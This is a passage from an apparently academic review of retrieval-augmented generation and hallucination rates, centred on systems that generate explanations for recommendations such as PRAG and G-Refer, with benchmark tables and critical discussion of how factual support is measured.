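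| System | Passages | Something false | Some correct knowledge | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% | 85.5% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% | 71.2% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% | 77.4% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% | 78.0% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |

Even the worst of these retrieval systems cut the share of replies with false content by more than two-thirds. The raters weren't independent, and because they saw a retrieved document beside each reply, they could probably tell which systems had used retrieval. These problems are very unlikely to explain the whole drop from 68% to 8%, but they may have widened the gap.

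Both systems whose output raters judged with 5 and with 25 passages made more errors with 25. RAG-Token also made more errors than RAG-Sequence, as one would expect if RAG-Token sometimes combines facts from passages about different things.

In one conversation about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART wrote that Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. RAG-Token correctly described him as a Frenchman born in 1977. FiD-RAG added that Henry was the current manager of Monaco, which was true when Shuster and colleagues' copy of Wikipedia was made but was no longer true.

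### Current models with and without search

Current models store far more facts in their weights than BART did and are unlikely to get Henry's nationality wrong, so retrieval might matter less now. The best test is to give the same model the same task with and without search.

Retrieval still makes a large difference on short factual questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on SimpleQA, a set of questions with short, fixed answers. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before answering, got 55% right and had a hallucination rate of 40%. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model scored 95.1% with web search. This is about the highest possible score, because roughly 3% of SimpleQA's entries are thought to be faulty.

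OpenAI also tested longer answers, using prompts from LongFact, which asks for detailed accounts of concepts or of particular objects such as people and places, and FActScore, which asks for biographies. Another OpenAI model, o3, listed the factual claims in each answer and used a browser to mark each one true, false or unsure. Two charts in the card, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, show the share of claims that were wrong.

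| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | gpt-5-thinking, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| LongFact, objects | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| FActScore biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

Browsing reduced errors in every row, and by about three-quarters for biographies. But gpt-5-thinking without browsing made fewer errors than o3 with it, so on these tasks switching from o3 to gpt-5-thinking reduced errors more than giving o3 browsing. The lowest figures are less reliable because the checker searched the same web as the models, so a model could repeat a false statement from a popular page and the checker could accept it. In a separate test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with people about 75% of the time, but when OpenAI inspected the disagreements, it found that the grader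 was often right.

More recent system cards are less helpful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model made substantially fewer errors than the previous model on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, but its section on hallucinations doesn't separate answers with browsing from answers without. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) that the card gives "barely any details" about OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark, not even the number of test items.

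Fan and colleagues provide a harder test than the GPT-5 card does. They wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, and had a language model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested models had to cite a source for every factual claim. Except in programming, an automatic judge took up to five claims from each answer, searched for the cited source and read its full text where it could, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was wrong or didn't support it. For programming, the judge checked whole answers for invented packages or functions.

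| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

On average, search halved the hallucination rate for one model and cut it by more than a quarter for the other, though Opus did slightly worse on programming with search and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. The judge seems fairly reliable. On a sample of more than 120 claims about research papers, its verdicts on whether the source supported the claim matched those of two human annotators 87.9% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

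However, a model without search has to cite from memory, and a true claim with a wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so part of the improvement is better referencing. On research papers, the share of claims with a bad reference fell with search from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2, though many claims still went beyond what the cited source supported. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

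### When the evidence is right, and when it is wrong

A live search can miss the relevant page, so these tests combine the effect of having evidence with the difficulty of finding it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) removes the need to search by putting the evidence in the prompt. It uses 2,925 questions about scientists, each with two candidates, and turns off all external tools. In one condition the models see only the two names, and in the other they also see a profile of each person.

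Given only names, the models had error rates ranging from 2.5% for Gemini to 37.2% for DeepSeek without reasoning. With the profiles, DeepSeek's rate fell to 3.4%, Claude's fell from 23.9% to 0.2% at its lower reasoning setting, and Gemini made no errors. These reductions are roughly the most that retrieval could achieve on such questions, since a retriever can at best deliver the right page every time.

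Retrieval should help most where the model knows nothing about the subject. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests this with questions about Aventuria, a fictional world. Without retrieval, two models of different sizes got average ratings of about 1.3, close to the bottom of the scale, on questions that a single passage could answer. Every version with retrieval did far better. The larger model had no advantage without retrieval. The smaller model made up names, while the larger one used real Aventurian names in the wrong places, which is arguably worse because such errors are harder to spot.

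Retrieving the wrong evidence can do more harm than retrieving none. *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026) tests a system that writes reports on chest X-rays, with 100 cases in each condition. Without retrieval, the system had a clinical F1 score, which measures how correct and complete the findings are, of 0.201. Retrieving relevant reports doubled the score to 0.402, but retrieving mismatched reports cut it to 0.043. The generator copied findings from the retrieved reports almost every time, whether or not they fitted the patient.

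Some recent evidence also supports the claim that retrieval makes text easier to check. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), models were better at detecting, locating and correcting hallucinations in existing text when they had web search results. Weaker models gained the most, but even with search, some did worse than the best models did without it.

### What changes with a recommendation

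Two conditions help retrieval in most of these tests. The output contains claims that someone can look up, such as a date of birth or the holder of an office, and the collection usually contains the answer. Explanations of recommendations only partly meet these conditions.

Retrieval can supply some of the facts in an explanation of a hotel recommendation. If the hotel has a rooftop pool, its reviews probably mention it. But the explanation should also include why this guest would like this hotel, and no existing document records that. The closest thing to a correct answer is the review the guest will write after the stay, which can't be retrieved yet.

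The retriever also has less information about what to look for when its input is a code for a guest and a code for a hotel than when it is a question such as "Who is the President of Peru?" It has to predict whether the guest cares more about the pool or the breakfast before choosing which reviews to fetch. Lewis and colleagues found a related problem in early story-writing experiments. The retriever learned to fetch the same documents whatever the input, the generator learned to ignore them, and the system performed no better than BART alone. They suspected that the task didn't clearly enough require facts, or that the long outputs gave the retriever too weak a training signal. Training on hotel reviews carries a similar risk, because the other reviews often contain nothing about what a particular guest chose to mention.

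Hotel reviews are also a worse collection to retrieve from than Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors try to settle on one account of each subject, whereas guests disagree about whether a pool is warm or a room is quiet. Nobody corrects a review after the hotel renovates. A new hotel may have only a handful of reviews, none of which cover what a particular guest cares about.

Recommendation suits retrieval well in other ways. A language model is likely to know little about a small hotel, so asking it about one is more like asking about Aventuria than about a famous footballer. Finding text about the right hotel is also easy, because review sites already group reviews by hotel. A system such as PRAG can search only that hotel's reviews, which prevents it from retrieving reviews of a different hotel, though the reviews it retrieves can still be irrelevant.

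## Retrieval applied to recommendation explanations

PRAG (Personalized Retriever Augmented Generator) has no question to guide its search for evidence, so it first predicts the gist of the review that a guest would write about a hotel. It then finds existing reviews of the hotel that are similar in meaning, and a question-answering model writes the explanation from them. Xie and colleagues also checked the explanations against existing reviews and were, to their knowledge, the first to evaluate the factuality of recommendation explanations.

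### Predicting the guest's review

A ready-made sentence encoder, MPNet, converts every review in the training data into a vector, which is a list of numbers. PRAG then gathers two groups of these vectors, one from the guest's reviews of other hotels and one from other people's reviews of this hotel.

Suppose the guest has praised swimming pools in two other cities, and the hotel's reviews cover its rooftop pool, its breakfast and its slow lift. For each of these reviews e, the network receives

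input for e = Φ(e) + vᵤ + vᵢ + c

where Φ(e) is the review's vector, vᵤ and vᵢ are learned vectors for the guest and the hotel, and c is a learned vector that marks which group the review belongs to. A two-layer transformer then adjusts each vector in light of the others, so the guest's old remarks about pools can affect how much the hotel's pool review matters. Language models normally track the order of their inputs, but PRAG doesn't, because a set of reviews has no order.

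The next step, personalized attention, sets the weight of each review. A small layer scores each review using the vectors for the review, the guest and the hotel, and sets any negative score to zero. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights. If the pool review scores 3, the breakfast review 1 and the lift review 0, the weights are 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The more common softmax formula would give 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the lift review would still have a little influence. Xie and colleagues wanted a formula that could discard irrelevant reviews completely.

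Another small network turns the weighted sum into a single vector Q, the latent query. In training, the guest's actual review is available, so the system can compare Q with it:

retrieval loss = distance between Q and Φ(actual review)

Q also feeds the rating prediction. The starting point is the sum described earlier, in which a guest factor γᵤ multiplied by an item factor γᵢ gives the match between the two. PRAG computes one of these factors from Q and adds a further term:

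predicted rating = MLP(Q) × γᵢ + wide(Q) + βᵤ + βᵢ + μ

Here MLP is a small neural network, wide is a single linear layer for simple patterns, βᵤ and βᵢ are the guest's and hotel's tendencies, and μ is the overall average. Q replaces the guest's factor in this version and the hotel's in the default version, where the first term becomes MLP(Q) × γᵤ. The rating loss is the squared error of the prediction, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

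PETER also learns from the guest's actual review, but it generates the explanation's text directly. PRAG's retriever only needs to produce a vector good enough to search with, so an error at this stage leads to a less relevant review, not directly to a false sentence.

### Subtracting the average

When Xie and colleagues searched with Q itself, the search tended to return much the same reviews for different guests. This is probably a result of the training. If the system can't tell whether a guest will write about the pool or the breakfast, the safest prediction is between the two, close to a review that praises the hotel in general.

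To address this, PRAG computes the query Q for a batch of other guests at the same hotel and subtracts the average of these queries from the guest's own Q. The result should capture what sets this guest apart.

Vectors of two numbers can show the effect. The first number represents general praise and the second represents interest in the pool. The guest's query is (0.9, 0.4), the average is (0.9, 0.1), a generic review is (0.95, 0.1), and a review of the pool is (0.3, 0.9). PRAG ranks reviews by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, because subtracting the average from the query changes the query's length. Before the subtraction, the generic review scores 0.95 and the pool review scores 0.67. Afterwards the query is (0, 0.3), and the pool review scores 0.95 while the generic review scores 0.10.

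The default version of PRAG replaces the hotel's factor with Q and averages over a batch of hotels rather than guests. This removes what the guest would write about any hotel and leaves what stands out about this one. Both versions should make the search more specific, but only the version that averages over guests directly removes what all guests have in common.

Subtracting one vector from another could also leave mostly noise. Xie and colleagues reasoned that if the remainder is meaningful, both versions should find similar reviews for the same guest and item, so they counted how many of the top five reviews the two had in common.

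| | Movies | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two retrievers | 2.87 | 2.44 | 2.50 |
| Random choice | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

About half of the reviews matched, far more than expected by chance, so the remainder isn't noise. However, the test doesn't show that the choice is personal, because two retrievers that both returned the hotel's most typical reviews to everyone would also agree. A better test would be whether the retrieved reviews are more similar to the guest's own later review than to other guests' reviews.

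The examples are more encouraging on this point. For one hotel, retrieval without subtraction returned generic reviews, while retrieval after subtraction returned only reviews about its looks, such as the refined decor, the interesting architecture and the "stunning" rooms. In the rooftop-pool example, all three retrieved reviews are about the pool.

### From reviews to a sentence

The retrieved reviews can cover several topics, so PRAG generates keywords to steer the explanation towards one or two of them. Xie and colleagues trained a small version of the language model GPT-2 to generate these keywords. In training, the model receives the vector of a real review and learns to output the five words in that review with the highest tf-idf, a score that favors words frequent in one text and rare in the rest. "Rooftop" would score higher than "hotel", for example. Because the target words and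 the vector always come from the same review, the model never has to learn to add information that its input lacks.

To explain a recommendation, PRAG gives this model the latent query and the retrieved reviews in vector form. In the pool example, the model returned "incredible", "beautiful", "view" and "floor". The first three match words in a retrieved review about the incredible city views from the beautiful pool, but "floor" doesn't appear in any of the three quoted reviews. The model works from vectors rather than text, so it can return words that no guest used.

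PRAG then asks "what was great?" if the match term in the rating formula is positive and "what was not good?" if it is negative. In the pool example the term was positive, so PRAG asked what was great. Xie and colleagues reason that the explanation should account for the match term because it is the part of the prediction specific to this guest and this hotel (though the wide term, which also uses Q, depends on both too). But if the match term took 0.1 off the 4.8 rating in the earlier example, PRAG would ask what was not good even though the predicted rating would still be a high 4.7.

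UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, receives the question, the keywords and the retrieved reviews, and writes the answer. It was already trained to answer from a text in its input, so Xie and colleagues didn't need to train it on thousands of reviews. To make it use the keywords, they first forced every answer to contain at least one, which sometimes produced ungrammatical sentences. They then rephrased 100 of these outputs by hand for each dataset and trained the model on the corrected versions, for at most ten passes through the data. After that, it could use the keywords without being forced.

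For the rooftop pool, the answer was the sentence containing "unspoiled views". The word "unspoiled" appears in neither the keywords nor the reviews, so the question-answering model must have added it at the last step, even though the retriever had worked correctly.

### The factuality test

Xie and colleagues generated 10,000 explanations with each model on each of three datasets: Amazon reviews of movies and TV, TripAdvisor reviews of hotels, and Yelp reviews of restaurants. They used an entailment model trained on MNLI to compare each explanation with the training reviews of the same item, and an explanation passed if it matched at least one review. They describe the test as checking whether the explanation entails a review, although the usual test is whether a review entails the explanation.

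| Model | Movies | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Att2Seq | 25.6% | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| NRT | 36.1% | 10.0% | 31.4% |
| PETER | 29.0% | 17.5% | 44.5% |
| PEPLER | 17.9% | 11.0% | 16.0% |
| PETER+ | 40.0% | 32.6% | 59.4% |
| PRAG | 88.8% | 80.1% | 86.2% |

On TripAdvisor, four in five of PRAG's explanations passed, compared with fewer than one in five from the best of the four models that had neither retrieval nor a hint. With 10,000 explanations per model, chance could shift each rate by only about one percentage point either way.

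PETER+ receives a word from the guest's actual review. Xie calls this an unfair advantage and treats the model as an upper bound, since a real system would have no such word. The hint raised PETER's score by 11 to 15 points, but PRAG, which receives no hint, scored 27 to 49 points higher than PETER+. So having something to say about the topic seems to matter more than knowing which topic the guest cares about.

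Still, PRAG also differs from the other models in having a question-answering model, a keyword step and a few hand-corrected examples, and the table doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of retrieval. Two other generators that used PRAG's retriever scored much lower, between 11.5% and 49%, so retrieval can't account for the whole gain.

The scores also depend on the evidence used to check the explanations. In another chapter of the thesis, Xie checked some of the same models against only the review that the user actually wrote. PETER passed 8.2% of the time on movies, 3.5% on TripAdvisor and 7.9% on Yelp, far below its scores in the table. Xie doesn't give a figure for PRAG on this narrower test, so PRAG's high scores don't show how often its explanations pick the point that mattered to that user.

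Every item in the test set also has reviews in the training set, so PRAG was never tested on a hotel that nobody had reviewed.

The gain in support did not make PRAG's rating predictions less accurate. Its root mean squared error, roughly the typical size of its mistakes in stars, was 0.79, 0.95 and 1.01 on the three datasets, the same as NRT's. PETER's was almost identical, and PEPLER's was much worse, between 1.25 and 1.71. Xie and colleagues call PRAG's accuracy state-of-the-art, but on these figures it only ties with NRT.

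### Retrieval for large language models

Later systems give retrieved material to general-purpose language models. These models produce more fluent text than PRAG's generator and accept longer inputs, but they also contain more information from training that could appear in an explanation without supporting evidence.

*G-Refer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) retrieves from a graph that links each user to the items they have bought or reviewed. Every user and item has a short profile in ordinary English. One retriever searches for users of the same item whose profiles resemble this user's, and for similar items. The other searches for paths through the graph. If two people have watched *Iron Man* and one has also watched *Doctor Strange*, the path through *Iron Man* is a reason to recommend *Doctor Strange* to the other.

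G-Refer chooses the paths by first training a neural network to predict which users and items belong together, then learning which links in the graph matter most to those predictions. A shortest-path search follows the important links and avoids users and items with very many connections, because a path through a very popular film explains little. The system keeps two paths, two users and two items, converts them into text, and puts them in the prompt with the profiles.

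Li and colleagues then train a Llama model to write the explanation from this prompt. They drop the 70% of training examples whose profiles alone resemble the correct explanation, so that the model has to practise using the retrieved material. They also want the model to ignore irrelevant retrieved material and rely on its internal knowledge instead, which they expect to reduce hallucination. That may work for famous films, but the model is unlikely to know much about a small restaurant.

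Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Recommendation Explanation Generation with Hierarchical Aggregation*, describe REXHA, which is closer to PRAG because it retrieves text from reviews. A language model summarizes the reviews in small groups, then summarizes the summaries, until there is one profile for the user and one for the item. REXHA then searches for relevant review summaries. One of its two kinds of query resembles PRAG's, but involves no prediction:

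query = (average vector of the user's reviews + average vector of the item's reviews) / 2

Sun and colleagues want REXHA's search to find reviews of similar items as well as the item in question, because people often read such reviews before deciding. This may help show what a user likes, but unlike PRAG's search, it could lead the generator to attribute one hotel's pool to another.

Rajpurohit and Patel (2026), in *X-KGRank*, use retrieval only where they expect the language model to need it. Their system splits 3,704 films at the median number of ratings. For the 1,849 more popular films, the model relies on what it learned in training. For the other 1,855, the system searches a graph for a connection between the user and the film. It tries a direct path first, then a shared genre, then films that the same people have rated, and inserts a placeholder if all of these fail. The prompt also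 contains the user's five highest-rated films and the title and genre of the recommended one.

This split makes sense if the model's memory is good for popular films and poor for obscure ones. But the graph contains only ratings, genres and links between films that the same people rated. It has nothing about directors, actors or plots, so even a perfect search can't supply evidence for most of what a model might write about a film.

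### Whether anyone checked support

Of these systems, only PRAG came with a measure of factual support. The table compares how their developers scored the explanations.

| System | Retrieved material | Automatic scores | Factual support |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAG | Reviews of the same item | Entailment, variety, resemblance to human writing | Measured |
| G-Refer | Similar users and items, paths between them | Ratings by GPT-3.5, similarity to the correct explanation, uniqueness | Assumed |
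| REXHA | Review summaries, including those of other items | Ratings by GPT-3.5, BERTScore | Assumed |
| X-KGRank | Paths based on ratings and genres | Length, structure, mention of titles and certain keywords | Not scored, but inspected by hand in some cases |

Removing retrieval from G-Refer lowered its BERTScore F1 from 0.400 to 0.388 on Yelp and from 0.459 to 0.447 on Google reviews. These differences are small, and BERTScore is a poor guide to whether claims are supported. G-Refer had higher BERTScore recall than XRec but lower precision (0.363 against 0.395 on Yelp). Li and colleagues accept some added noise in return for more complete explanations, which is questionable if the aim is to avoid unsupported claims. They also asked five senior researchers to choose the better of G-Refer's and XRec's explanations for 20 recommendations per dataset. The researchers usually chose G-Refer's,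 but they were not asked whether its claims were true.

An example that Li and colleagues present as a success shows what these scores can miss. A user's profile mentions tacos, baseball and coffee shops, and the recommended business serves craft beer. The retriever finds similar users who like craft beer, and G-Refer recommends the place for its beers, its friendly staff and "new and unique brews like the hazy IPA". This explanation is more specific than XRec's generic one, and it correctly mentions the beer. The friendly staff and hazy IPA may be true details, but they don't appear in the profiles, retrieved text or correct explanation that Li and colleagues print.

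In the other example, the retrieved path runs from the user to a skincare shop, to another customer, to a restaurant, to a third customer who likes frozen yogurt, and then to a frozen-yogurt shop. G-Refer's explanation correctly mentions yogurt, while XRec's recommends the shop for its Thai food. However, the shop's profile already lists frozen yogurt in many flavors, so the path adds only a rather weak reason to think this user might like yogurt.

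Retrieval sometimes lowered REXHA's scores. When Sun and colleagues built the profiles from a random sample of reviews, adding retrieval reduced BERTScore F1 on Amazon books from 0.432 to 0.409. With the full profiles, it raised the score from 0.435 to 0.440. They suggest that the model does worse when retrieved reviews contradict a poor profile. Such contradictions could well lead to factual errors, but we can't tell from BERTScore whether they did.

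Rajpurohit and Patel state that their quality score doesn't assess accuracy. They compared three language models on 16 cases from four users. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored highest, at 0.97, but wrote that John Landis directed the thriller *52 Pick-Up* and that Dan Aykroyd was in the cast. John Frankenheimer directed it, and Aykroyd isn't in it. Mistral-7B, a larger model, scored lower, at 0.94, but correctly named Val Kilmer and Jim Carrey as stars of *Batman Forever*.

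Rajpurohit and Patel nevertheless suggest that retrieval makes model size less important, because the path supplies much of the factual content. Their examples are evidence against this. The graph has no information about casts, so both models relied on what they had learned in training, and the larger one recalled them more accurately.

Retrieval can also return the same evidence for very different films. A test request for a mind-bending thriller produced both *What Lies Beneath*, a reasonable choice, and *Twister*, a film about tornadoes that carries the genre tag "Thriller". Both films had the same retrieved path, which ran through *Girl, Interrupted* and one other viewer. A third language model, Flan-T5-large, then described *Twister* as a mind-bending thriller with unexpected twists, repeating the request as if it were a fact about the film.

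### A later measurement

Wang later measured G-Refer's factual errors while testing a new system, PURE, which retrieves selected paths from a graph of facts about items. A program extracts the features that each explanation mentions and compares them with the item's known attributes. The error rate is

average over explanations of (mentioned features missing from the item's attributes / all mentioned features)

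All the systems used Llama-3.1-8B, which removes differences in the underlying language model.

| System | Retrieval | Books | Movies and TV | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEPLER | No | 41.1% | 35.5% | 52.6% |
| LLMXRec | No | 38.6% | 31.5% | 48.9% |
| LLM2ER | No | 35.2% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| KG-Flat | Yes | 44.5% | 38.5% | 55.1% |
| G-Refer | Yes | 11.2% | 9.5% | 18.6% |
| PURE | Yes | 9.8% | 8.2% | 7.3% |

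G-Refer's error rate is less than half that of any of the three systems without retrieval, so Li and colleagues' assumption of better support was at least partly right. The figures need some caution because Wang adapted the other systems to the new set-up, and because a list of attributes may omit a true detail such as the hazy IPA. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap this large.

Wang also tested PURE with only the graph removed, which isolates the effect of retrieval better than comparing different systems. Errors rose from 9.8% to 42.5% on books, from 8.2% to 38.2% on movies and from 7.3% to 35.6% on Yelp. A version that retrieved only facts directly linked to the item did about as well as the full system, with errors of 9.1%, 8.8% and 6.8%. The longer paths through other items therefore added almost nothing to factual support. Wang includes them to match the explanation to the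 user's tastes.

KG-Flat is the exception. It retrieves facts by vector similarity and gives them to the language model as plain text, which is close to basic retrieval-augmented generation. It made more errors than the systems without retrieval on all three datasets. Wang doesn't break these errors down, so they could come from retrieving irrelevant facts or from generating text that didn't match the relevant ones.

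## The case that retrieval alone is not enough

A generator's output depends on both the retrieved text and how the generator learned to use it. A second position in this debate is that the generator matters most, and that retrieval helps only if developers build the generator to stick to its source. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the PRAG paper itself, in which Xie and colleagues got much worse results when they connected their retriever to two other generators.

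### One retriever, three generators

The other two generators are SUM, a summarizer, and Optimus, a language model that writes from a vector. The table shows how many explanations passed the entailment test and the best score from the four models that had neither retrieval nor a hint.

| System | Movies | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAG | 88.8% | 80.1% | 86.2% |
| SUM | 49.0% | 29.5% | 30.8% |
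| Optimus | 25.1% | 22.8% | 11.5% |
| Best without retrieval | 36.1% (NRT) | 17.5% (PETER) | 44.5% (PETER) |

On TripAdvisor, all three retrieval systems beat the older models. On Yelp, SUM and Optimus both scored below PETER, which does not use retrieval, and Optimus scored below all four older models.

Xie and colleagues nevertheless write that the three retrieval systems "consistently outperform" models that represent users and items only as vectors. They present this as a finding about factuality too, but the scores they cite measure variety and resemblance to human writing. On factuality, SUM and Optimus beat the best of the older models in only three of six comparisons, and Xie and colleagues concede in their next paragraph that the two systems' improvement was limited.

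Xie and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. To train SUM, they retrieved the reviews most similar to each review and had the model reconstruct the original from them. The original can contain details that the retrieved reviews lack, so SUM, like the older models, learns to add details of its own. PRAG's question-answering model learned from questions whose answers were in the accompanying text, so its training encouraged this much less.

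SUM and PRAG's generator both started from the same pretrained model, T5, so a difference in size can't explain the gap. But besides having a different training task, PRAG's generator also received a question and keywords, and it was trained on 100 hand-corrected answers per dataset. A narrow question may lead to safer text whatever the training. Optimus receives only the average of the reviews' vectors, not their words, and averaging a review about the pool with one about breakfast may lose the details of both. Testing SUM with the keywords, or PRAG without them, would help separate these effects.

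### Training on facts that the input lacks

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) found similar problems in conversation data in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. They studied standard datasets in which each reply is supposed to draw on a given text. More than 60% of the human replies contained hallucinations, and models trained on these datasets hallucinated even more. This fits what Maynez and colleagues found with news summaries, but it doesn't show how models would behave if the data were repaired.

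Wang and Ge (2026), in *Align Generative Artificial Intelligence with Human Preferences*, repaired the data for a system that writes hotel managers' replies to TripAdvisor reviews. In one of their examples, a guest complains that a motel has no reception and no staff on site. The manager replies that staff are five to ten minutes away and that the cheaper rooms had sold out by the time of the guest's stay. A model that receives only the review can't know either fact.

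To fix this, Wang and Ge had GPT-4 list the facts in each manager's reply that were missing from the review, and added the list to the input. The model, LLaMA2-70B-Chat, then learned to predict

reply, given review + missing facts

where ordinary training would give it the review alone. The lists were available only in training. When the finished model replies to a new review, it receives no list, but it has learned that such facts come from the input.

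Three people who had stayed in hotels then checked the replies to 40 negative reviews. They listed every objective fact in them that neither appeared in the review nor followed from it.

| System | Invented facts per reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on managers' replies, missing facts not added | 5.825 |
| Trained on managers' replies, missing facts added | 0.067 |
| No training on managers' replies, facts retrieved | 0.283 |

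The first two systems differ only in whether the training input included the missing facts. The model invented almost six facts per reply without them and about one in every 15 replies with them. Forty reviews is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

The third system, the original chat model with retrieval, searches facts that GPT-4 extracted from the same hotel's other replies. If there are no such facts, it writes from the review alone. Its replies contained far less invented information than those of the model trained on managers' replies without being given the missing facts. Training on human examples therefore seems to have caused most of the hallucination here.

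Another result is consistent with the missing facts being the cause. Ordinary training on managers' replies raised the rescaled BERTScore F1 from 0.237 to 0.283 for positive reviews but lowered it from 0.154 to 0.109 for negative ones. Managers put more facts into their replies to complaints, so those replies contain more details that the model learns to imitate but can't know. BERTScore doesn't measure whether a reply's claims are supported, though.

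A model could also avoid inventing facts by saying very little. On negative reviews, human judges preferred the repaired system's replies to GPT-4's in 71.8% of comparisons and preferred GPT-4's in 7.2%, so the repaired system's replies were at least not empty. But a polite reply to a complaint can do well with few facts, while an explanation of a recommendation needs some. The same repair could work for explanations, but the training input would have to include the facts mentioned in the guest's review, such as a slow lift.

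### Unsupported claims with the evidence in the prompt

General-purpose models also make claims their evidence doesn't support, even though they don't need training on hotel reviews to write about a hotel. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested six such models from 2023 with the evidence in the prompt. Two annotators independently marked the unsupported or contradicted words in each of 17,790 responses, with a third review where they differed considerably. At least one such passage appeared in 43.1% of the responses.

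One task is close to explaining a recommendation. The models had to write an objective overview of a restaurant or nightlife business from up to three customer reviews and its Yelp record, which lists features such as parking, WiFi and outdoor seating. In another task, they answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages. The table gives the share of responses with at least one hallucination.

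| Model | Yelp overviews | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.3% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4 | 28.1% | 4.9% |
| Llama-2-70B | 83.5% | 32.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.7% | 38.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 95.2% | 40.3% |
| All six | 68.6% | 29.1% |

Every model did much worse on the overviews, partly because of the format of the record. When the WiFi field was blank, for example, some models wrote that the business had no WiFi. The annotators also counted true statements, such as that a restaurant takes credit cards, as hallucinations if the evidence didn't mention them, so the rates measure whether the evidence supports a statement, not whether it is true.

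The overviews are also much longer than a typical explanation, so they have more room for error. GPT-4 produced 0.27 hallucinated passages per hundred words of overview. At that rate, about 5% of 20-word explanations would contain one. Llama-2-13B produced 1.53 per hundred words, which would affect roughly one in three explanations of that length.

These models are old, but researchers still use the data. *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset for retrieval-augmented generation with human hallucination labels precise enough to test detectors word by word. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a slightly smaller set of the question-answering responses, with similar hallucination rates.

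*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) covers somewhat newer models. It draws on FaithBench, in which people labelled summaries of 75 articles written by ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hallucinations were still frequent, but FaithBench uses articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so its rates would overstate how often these models err on ordinary text. FaithBench also separates additions supported by general knowledge, labelled benign, from unwanted ones. In the more recent test by Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 with web search still made many claims that went beyond their cited sources.

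### Evidence that doesn't answer the question

A retriever can return text about the right subject that still doesn't contain the answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient for a question if

there is some plausible answer to the question, given the information in the context

The statement "Ali lives in Paris" isn't sufficient to answer the question "What country does Ali live in?", because it could mean Paris, Texas. It becomes sufficient if the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. Context can be sufficient even if the answer it supports is false. For example, an old review that says a hotel's pool is open is sufficient to answer whether the pool is open, even if the hotel has since closed it.

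Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a system can do it before it writes an answer. Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label contexts, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. It labeled the context as insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in Musique, a standard test set.

A model with insufficient context should say that it doesn't know. The models often gave a wrong answer instead, and adding retrieved text made them less likely to abstain. The share of questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Retrieval also produced more correct answers, but some of the new answers were wrong. Joren and colleagues suggest that any relevant-looking text may make a model more confident.

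The larger models usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient. Smaller ones, such as Gemma 2, often gave wrong answers or abstained even then. So better retrieval would fix only some of the errors.

Joren and colleagues studied questions with short answers, but they mention that a request to summarize reviews of five-star hotels in Mallorca could raise the same problem if the retrieved reviews cover other hotels. Whether the retrieved text is sufficient for an explanation depends heavily on the question. Three reviews of a rooftop pool can answer PRAG's question, "What was great?", because any positive review can, but they can't fully explain why a particular guest would like a particular hotel. PRAG's high scores may be partly due to asking a question that reviews can answer.

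### Evidence that conflicts with memory

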